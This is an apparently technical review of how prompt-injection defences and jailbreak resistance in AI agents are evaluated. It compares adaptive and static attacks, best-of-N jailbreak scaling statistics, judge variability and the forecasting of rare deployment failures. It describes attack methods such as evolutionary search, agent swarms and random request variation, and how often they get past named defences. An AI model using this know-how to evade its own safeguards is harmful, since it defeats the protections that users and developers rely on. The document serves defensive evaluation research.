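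| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
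| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Nasr and colleagues accurately report that the attack success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%, but the low starting point is largely due to the underlying model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting showed little benefit even in the static test.

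PIGuard resisted attacks best on three of the four models. But with PIGuard, Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will probably block some attacks too. PromptGuard lowered Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks by only two percentage points, but it stopped very few attacks.

The team concludes that the prompting defences make a model no more robust than having no defence. The GPT-5 Mini results don't quite support this, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. However, the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and each figure comes from a single run per scenario. The team expects that several runs in parallel would also have a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

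### People against programs

Human contestants and the evolutionary search attacked the same defended models on 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. People watching an agent can understand why an attempt failed and try a quite different idea. A program searching over text has less to guide it, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

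But the contestants also had an advantage in numbers. The comparison treats them as one attacker, so it sets hundreds of independent attempts against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are therefore good evidence that a crowd finds more successful attacks than a single run of the search, but weak evidence that one skilled person does.

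The contest also shows that the same results can look very different on average and in the worst case. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON blocked nearly all submissions but still failed by the worst-case measure, because at least one attacker got through.

Automated attackers have since become much stronger. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 16 agents that share notes and can try up to 320 inputs for each scenario. The paper also reports that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and suggests that human attackers may be running out of ideas. But the researchers were replaying attacks that people had written against other models, so the figure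 is weak evidence of how well new human attacks would work.

Their own results depended heavily on which model ran the attack. They tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios with its external protections switched off. None of the three weaker Gemini models used as attackers succeeded within 150 tries, so a tester with only those models would have reported a perfect score. With Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded on 13 scenarios within 150 tries and on 34 within the full budget. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so these rates may overstate how often Argon would do something damaging.

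### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train on it or on similar attacks, and keep whichever version of a defence scores best. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the model has been fitted to those attacks. An attack can also stop working on newer models even if nobody trains on it. The fixed attack in the table never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded on 75% of the scenarios when the model had no defence.

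Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, compare two defended versions of the same model, one using Meta-SecAlign and the other using their new method, SecOPD. AgentDojo's fixed attack had similar success rates against both, 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% for SecOPD. On a different test, the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against each defence, and it succeeded on 94.0% of examples for Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% for SecOPD.

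Training a model on adaptive attacks doesn't necessarily protect it from unfamiliar ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on injections generated by an adaptive attacker, which had mostly repeated two patterns that worked. The model got better at resisting similar attacks, but the success rate of an unfamiliar attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

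Static scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to security. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a 0.5% attack success rate on another test, InjecAgent. When *Heads of Security* (2026) reproduced their procedure, 90% to 95% of the model's outputs were in an invalid format, so they couldn't count as successful attacks. With a different format, the attack success rate was 5%, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

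Testing with a generic optimised attack can overstate a defence's robustness just as much. In *LocalAlign* (2026), standard GCG had a 0.00% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, while attacks with no optimisation had 1.44%. As with image classifiers, an optimised attack that does worse than a simple one suggests a weak search. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms designed by AI agents reached a 100% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign.

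### How powerful should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues didn't limit the attacker's computation because they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Cryptographers make a similar assumption and call a cipher secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) isn't secure by that standard. Removing the limit also keeps a defence from looking good merely because its tester had little money or gave up early.

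The objection is that real attackers have limited resources, so a defence that makes attacks take ten times the resources could be well worth having. Schwinn and colleagues want threat models to include the attacker's computational effort, because this describes real attacks better. They also think an attacker who can change an input without limit is more useful for checking that a test works than for modelling a realistic threat.

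This objection is weak against the AgentDojo results. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario, and successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An attacker who can query the system at all can probably make that many. But the objection is right that a final success rate leaves out how much harder a defence makes the attack. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to produce Meta-SecAlign raised the median from 14 queries to 37, which made attacks harder, but not by enough to matter much.

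The results aren't comparable across the twelve defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because they mostly followed each defence's original test. Success against StruQ meant making the model output a chosen phrase, while success against Circuit Breakers meant getting a harmful answer, so the two 100% results describe different failures. The paper's purpose was to show that the original tests were misleading, which doesn't require ranking the defences. The comparison is fairer within AgentDojo because the scenarios and the search were the same.

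For each defence, the team also chose the attack it thought most likely to succeed. This is a reasonable way to judge a defence, because a real attacker can choose too and needs only one attack that works. It would be a serious flaw in a comparison of attack methods. Some of the attack success rates may be too low, since another attack might have done better.

In the retest, attackers adapted to each system and made many more attempts than in the original tests, so we can't tell from most of the results how much each change contributed. MELON is a partial exception. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON works. Knowing the design added 19 points, but the search already succeeded on most scenarios without it.

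### Replies and later retests

Sizhe Chen, the lead author of both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, has accepted the finding. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they attribute this to two mistakes in its training. The training used only weak, fixed attacks, and it kept the model close to the original, undefended model even on inputs that contained an injection, which preserved some of the behaviour they wanted to remove.

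Their new method, SecPO, uses a different reference. The developers insert the injections themselves, so they also have a clean copy of each input. If $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ is the model they would like to have, it should satisfy

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The ideal model responds to an input containing an injection exactly as the original model responds to the same input without the injection. The new model was also trained on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 candidates. With 800 attempts per scenario, the evolutionary search from the 2025 retest succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo scenarios against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

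This is a large improvement, and the new model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks. However, the defence's developers ran the attacks themselves. Their search also had a lower success rate against Meta-SecAlign than the 96% in the original retest, so the two set-ups weren't equivalent. An attack designed for SecPO might do better.

An independent retest by He and colleagues found the same kind of weakness but much lower attack success rates. It covered seven of the twelve defences on two small models, using six adaptive attacks. One attack, a version of the evolutionary search with 200 queries per scenario, succeeded on Qwen3-4B 57.5% of the time with no defence, 50.0% with PIGuard and 25.0% with Meta-SecAlign. This nearly reverses the earlier results, in which PIGuard was among the strongest defences and attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. A ranking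 of defences based on one model and one attack may not hold for others.

Averaged over the defences on that model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of this rise comes from the choice of cases. The static figure covers 420 cases, but the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. A fair comparison would use the same cases for both.

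Gradient attacks on text still succeed less often than other searches. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, a gradient attack, with a black-box search in which one language model writes the attacks and another scores them. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the black-box search 45.2%. The black-box search's success depended on which model wrote the attacks, partly because models with safety training sometimes refused to help. A tester could mistake such a refusal for evidence that the target is robust.

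The 2025 retest left out a promising group of defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model against an attacker who knows the rules they enforce. It treats whether they can resist a strong adaptive attack as an open question.

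Some evidence suggests that protections outside the model can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from models in nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited this kind of check because the secrets could be specified in advance. Writing code that recognises every harmful answer would be much harder.

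## Repeated attempts at the same request

The adaptive attackers in the retest used each failure to choose their next input. An attacker can also repeat the same request and rely on the randomness in the model's answers.

The simplest attack is best-of-N. The attacker makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request, sends it, and repeats this until an answer counts as harmful or N attempts have failed. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once, without changes. With random changes, it gave at least one harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate rose from 0% with one unchanged request to 50% within 10,000 attempts. These models date from 2024,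 so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still disagree about how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

### How the rate grows with attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $\theta$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-\theta)^N$, as with any repeated sampling. Averaging over requests, which have different values of $\theta$, gives

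$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big]$$

For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged across requests, this chance shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are harder.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the success rate with one attempt. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over this density gives an exact answer:

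$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\,d\theta} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large $N$ the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

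The requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts are mostly those whose per-attempt success probability $\theta$ is below about $1/N$, and the share of a Beta distribution below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is small, many requests are extremely hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly with $N$.

The table compares three sets of requests on which a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time. Feng and colleagues use Beta(0.4, 4) in their own simulations.

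| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89.4% | 52.3% |

With one attempt per request, the expected share of requests broken is about 9% whether the chance of breaking a request follows Beta(0.4, 4) or Beta(0.1, 1). With 1,000 attempts per request, the share broken at least once rises by 80 percentage points under Beta(0.4, 4) but only 43 under Beta(0.1, 1). The difference comes from the requests that are hardest to break. About 12% of requests under Beta(0.4, 4) have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on a given attempt, compared with 50% under Beta(0.1, 1).

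For a given average one-attempt success rate, the success rate over repeated attempts grows fastest when all requests are equally hard. Real requests differ in difficulty, so a tester who puts the average rate into the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ will overestimate the success rate after $N$ attempts, often by a lot. The differences in difficulty are partly the same from model to model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took to break, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

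### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER for this. They tested it on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. One attack changed the text at random, another used a trained model to write text to add to the request, and the third used a reasoning model to reword the request. The researchers ran each combination 10,000 times per request to establish the true success rate at 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict that rate from 100 of those runs.

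Taking each request's observed success rate as its true rate goes wrong for requests that never succeeded in the sample. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of failing in all of the first 100. Its estimated success rate would then be zero, although it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

SABER instead finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed success counts most likely across all the requests together. A request with no successes can then still have a small chance of breaking. The version that worked best starts from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and uses only the estimate of $\alpha$:

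$$\text{predicted ASR@}N = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, the attack that adds text to the request succeeded on 66.88% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini after 200 attempts, with a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.16. By 1,000 attempts, the remaining 33.12% should shrink to $(200/1000)^{0.16} \approx 0.77$ of its size, which predicts a success rate of 74.4%. The actual rate was 75.16%.

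Across the twelve combinations, SABER's predictions from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The 1.66 figure comes from averaging the paper's detailed results, but its introduction gives 1.25. Five combinations had true rates above 98%, which made them easier to predict. On the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the simple method, so SABER's advantage doesn't depend on the easy cases. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5%, where the true rate was 88.6%.

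The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the attack almost always or almost never succeeded on too many of the requests. Each set of fitted values applies to only one combination of attack, model, judge and request set, and changing any of these may change the forecast. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a closely related model to predict both jailbreaks and success at mathematics and coding, and made more of their attempts on the harder problems.

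### How many attempts an attacker needs

The same formula can be turned around to estimate how many attempts it takes to break a chosen share $\tau$ of the requests. Feng and colleagues call this number Budget@$\tau$:

$$N_\tau \approx \left(\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{(1-\tau)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Both sets of requests start at a 9.1% success rate, but reaching 90% takes about 1,170 attempts per request under Beta(0.4, 4) and about 6 billion under Beta(0.1, 1). The paper says at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly, but this is a slip, because under its own formula a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow slowly.

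Predictions based on 200 attempts per request estimated that breaking 95% of the requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are useful, but they are all close to the 200 attempts already made. Estimates further from 200 are much less certain, especially when $\alpha$ is small, because $1/\alpha$ is then a large exponent. Budget@$\tau$ also counts every attempt equally, although some kinds of attempt take far more resources than others.

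Some requests may be impossible to break with a particular attack, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. If a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$, however many attempts are made. The basic Beta model assumes that every request has some chance of breaking. Feng and colleagues also give a version that allows for unbreakable requests, but 100 failed attempts can't distinguish an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

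The best attack can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adding text to the request worked better than making random changes when each attack had a single attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 93% for random changes and 75% for added text. In the fitted distribution, adding text nearly always works on some requests and hardly ever on others, so repeating it helps less. A tester who compared the two attacks with one attempt each would choose the wrong one for an attacker who can keep trying.

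### Does the curve follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate for many models was close to

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model. When the success rate is near 100%, the left side is almost the same as $1-\text{ASR@}N$, so this matches the power law that SABER derives, with $b = \alpha$. Using results up to 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final rates at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

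The power law seems to conflict with the exponential decline for each request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolve this by looking at how many requests have very small values of $\theta$. If the density of $\theta$ near zero is close to $C\theta^{b-1}$, then for large $N$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-N\theta}\, C\theta^{b-1}\,d\theta = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

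They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so an exact power law requires this shape near zero. The Beta distribution has this shape by construction, so SABER's power law follows from its assumption about the requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the data from the best-of-N experiments and found that the failure rate on individual requests fell exponentially, as expected. Their account also explains why the success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. It was the only model for which the attack eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

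Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the curve can change from a power law towards an exponential when the attacker adds optimised text to the prompt. They propose the formula

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

where $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest probability of a safe answer on any request. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. But if the optimised text gives even the hardest request a 1% chance of breaking, no request has more than a $0.99^{1000}$ chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, which is about 1 in 23,000. They saw the exponential pattern on Llama-3.2-3B but not on a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, where the curve stayed close to a power law under attack.

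In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and this explanation of the crossover. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier $E$, each attempt succeeds with probability about $e^{-E}$, and the barriers follow a bell curve across requests. This gives fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate. On a small Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A Beta distribution also produces a rising exponent at first, because its power law holds only for large $N$, but the exponent should then level off at $\alpha$, and Biroli found no sign of that.

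The barrier model, with its rising exponent, also gave better forecasts. Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 random variations of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations. For two Qwen models, the barrier model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only once fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to survive, so the choice of forecast made little difference to the predicted success rate.

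Biroli attributes the crossover to the limited number of requests in a test set. An average over $P$ requests is a sum of $P$ exponentials. After enough attempts, only the hardest request has a real chance of surviving, and the curve becomes

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{1}{P}\,(1-\theta_{\min})^N$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the success probability for that request. This is a pure exponential even if the wider population of requests follows some other law. In support, Biroli took random subsets of the 400 test requests and found that the crossover came later in larger subsets.

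This is good evidence that a small test set can produce a crossover, but it doesn't show that the one reported by Halder and colleagues arose that way. Biroli's experiments used random variations, mostly random noise in the model's internal representation of the prompt, rather than optimised text. The contrast between attacked and unattacked models doesn't settle the question either, because optimised text that makes the hardest request easier to break would also move the finite-set crossover to smaller $N$. A more useful test would repeat the optimised attack with many more requests. If the crossover moved to larger $N$, the size of the test set would explain it. If it stayed in place, the attack probably does give every request some minimum chance of breaking.

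If the exponent rises, forecasts that assume a fixed one would be too low. This fits the underestimates that Hughes and colleagues found, and Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates. However, the barrier model has been tested only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and its best forecasting evidence comes from two of them.

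### When a hundred attempts are only one

All these formulas assume that each attempt is an independent draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their own experiments violated this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose the most likely token at each step. The 100 attempts were in effect copies of one attempt. Each answer looked normal on its own, so reading the answers didn't reveal the problem.

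The researchers raised the temperature, reran the experiments and now recommend dividing the number of different answers to each request by the number of attempts. This ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio needs investigation but isn't always an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

How much an attacker gains from repeating a request depends on the defence. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked prompt is pointless, so the attacker has to vary the text. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter called LlamaGuard-3 with 100 requests and 100 attempts at each, using a published way of disguising requests. The attack succeeded on 13 requests when they used the same disguised prompt every time, and on 57 when they varied the wording inside the disguise.

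Varying the text of a request helps an attacker only if it changes something the filter responds to. Zhang and colleagues compared paraphrases with random spelling changes that produced about as many distinct prompts. The paraphrases got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than the spelling changes did, but got past another on 33 more. Two attackers may therefore both report 100 attempts even though one gave the defence far more real chances to fail.

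Another defence, SAGE, instructs the model to assess whether a request is harmful and then answer it in the same response, so each new attempt resamples both the safety decision and the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 requests at normal temperature and 16 at temperature zero, compared with 96 and 83 without a defence. Setting the temperature to zero therefore reduced the attack's success much more against SAGE than against the undefended model. Using a separate checking model with a fixed verdict reduced this effect on most of the models tested.

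On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard-3 stopped 95.6%. Yet over 100 attempts at each request, the attack succeeded at least once on 12 of 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with LlamaGuard-3. If the attempts had been independent and the requests equally hard, the attack would have succeeded on about 18 requests with SAGE and 99 with LlamaGuard-3. LlamaGuard-3's failures were concentrated on a few requests that it repeatedly let through.

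An attacker can try a request again by changing the prompt, by sampling new answers to the same prompt, or both. Hughes and colleagues compared 500 random variations of each request with 500 answers to the unaltered request. On three leading models, the variations had success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high. In Biroli's fitted models, a new answer to the same variation at first helped about as much as a new variation, but additional answers began to help less after the first 2 to 15, depending on the model.

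### Random variation in the results

A jailbreak that works once may fail the next time. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded against six leading models and sent each one again 100 times. The prompts produced harmful answers 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

Some of this inconsistency follows from choosing prompts because they succeeded, as a few will have been lucky. The Beta model gives a similar result for fresh attempts at the same request. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance that an independent second attempt also succeeds is

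$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]} = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

After one attempt at a request succeeds, the chance that another attempt at the same request succeeds is 26% if success rates across requests follow Beta(0.4, 4) and 52% if they follow Beta(0.1, 1). Repetition helps less under Beta(0.1, 1), but successes are easier to reproduce because they come mainly from a few easy requests.

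Testers can avoid some of this variation by taking only the model's most likely answer, but they may then miss failures. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reran four attacks on four open models in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*. They sampled up to 50 answers per prompt, and sometimes 500, instead of one fixed answer, and the attack success rate rose by as much as 48 percentage points. They also found that most of the methods these attacks use to optimise prompts had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Some of an optimised attack's success may therefore come from giving the model more chances to fail, which is a reason to compare attacks at the same number of samples.

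The judge also adds variation. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models and asked the judge for up to ten verdicts. Counting a jailbreak as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful" gave an attack success rate 12 to 24 points lower than using a single verdict. The reduction disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the inconsistency in this test came from the judge rather than from the jailbreaks. When all ten verdicts had to be "harmful", raising the judge's temperature from zero to one lowered the measured success rate of one attack from 86% to 32%.

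Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published success rates are inflated because they count jailbreaks that work only some of the time. This criticism is fair if the question is whether other people can reuse a prompt, but less persuasive if an attacker needs only one harmful answer and can discard the rest. The expected probability that all $k$ attempts succeed is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^k]$, which falls as $k$ grows, while ASR@$N$ rises with $N$.

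A judge at temperature zero gives more consistent verdicts, but they can still be wrong, and repeated attempts give it more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, even if every answer is harmless. This is why Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand. In Biroli's experiments on one Qwen model, people agreed that an answer was harmful in only 14% of the cases flagged by the main judge, compared with 79% for the stricter HarmBench judge. Biroli's forecasts stayed accurate with the stricter judge, but the success rates measured with the main judge are a poor estimate of real harm.

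An answer can also count as harmful without helping the attacker much. In the first round of tests of SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found at least one harmful answer for 67 of 100 requests, but an answer with useful operational details for only 24.

Success counts also vary between runs when they depend on rare events. In repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate per attempt changed by at most 0.32 points, but the number of requests broken on Gemma-2-9B fell from 15 to 8. A tester can't always remove this variation by fixing the settings. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

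## Rare failures in large-scale use

Popular models answer billions of prompts a day, so ordinary use gives them many chances to fail, much as repeated attempts at one request do. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a small test in which none have happened yet.

### Four measures of risk

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in every 10,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.0001.

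Suppose a deployment contains $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities, $\max_i p_i$.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It counts queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$.

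The table compares two imaginary deployments of 10,000 queries.

| | One bad query | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | 0.6 for one query, 0 for the rest | 0.0001 for every query |
| Worst-query risk | 60% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.5) | 0.01% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 60% | 63% |

The two deployments have nearly equal aggregate risk, but a developer could fix the first by blocking one query, while the second has no fix that simple. A tester who drew 1,000 of the queries and sampled one answer to each would probably miss both problems. The chance of seeing no failures is 94% for the first deployment and 90% for the second.

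### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

To forecast the worst-query risk, the tester estimates $Q_p(n)$, the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The first step is to measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back to a valid probability.

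The tester then takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. The method assumes that $\log S$ falls in a straight line as the score rises:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

An ordinary least squares fit gives $a$ and $b$. Setting $S = 1/n$ and converting the score back to a probability gives

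$$-\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right side shrinks as $n$ grows, and the forecast probability rises towards 1.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst of 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ for the worst of 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The next two tenfold increases each divide it by 1.5, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, although the line reaches only 0.01% within the test's range.

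The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail thins exponentially. Zhou (2026) provides some indirect support in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, finding tails of roughly this kind in the toxicity scores of four models' answers after rescaling the scores. But Zhou also found that small tests give unreliable estimates of a tail's shape. An apparent difference between two versions of a model shrank about 30-fold when the test grew from 2,000 prompts to 30,000.

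### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments small enough to measure in full. They chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and had a model without refusal training write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each. The queries were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the tested model's replies. They divided the queries into tests of 100 to 1,000 and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and ran them on two Claude models and the base version of each.

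Estimating every elicitation probability by sampling would have taken a great deal of compute. In the main experiments, the researchers instead computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

The forecast worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a log-normal fit were too low 72% of the time. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

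Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, forecasts from 100 test queries were no better than the log-normal fit, with an average error of 2.15 orders of magnitude against 2.10. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts' average error fell to 1.29 and the log-normal fit's to 2.03.

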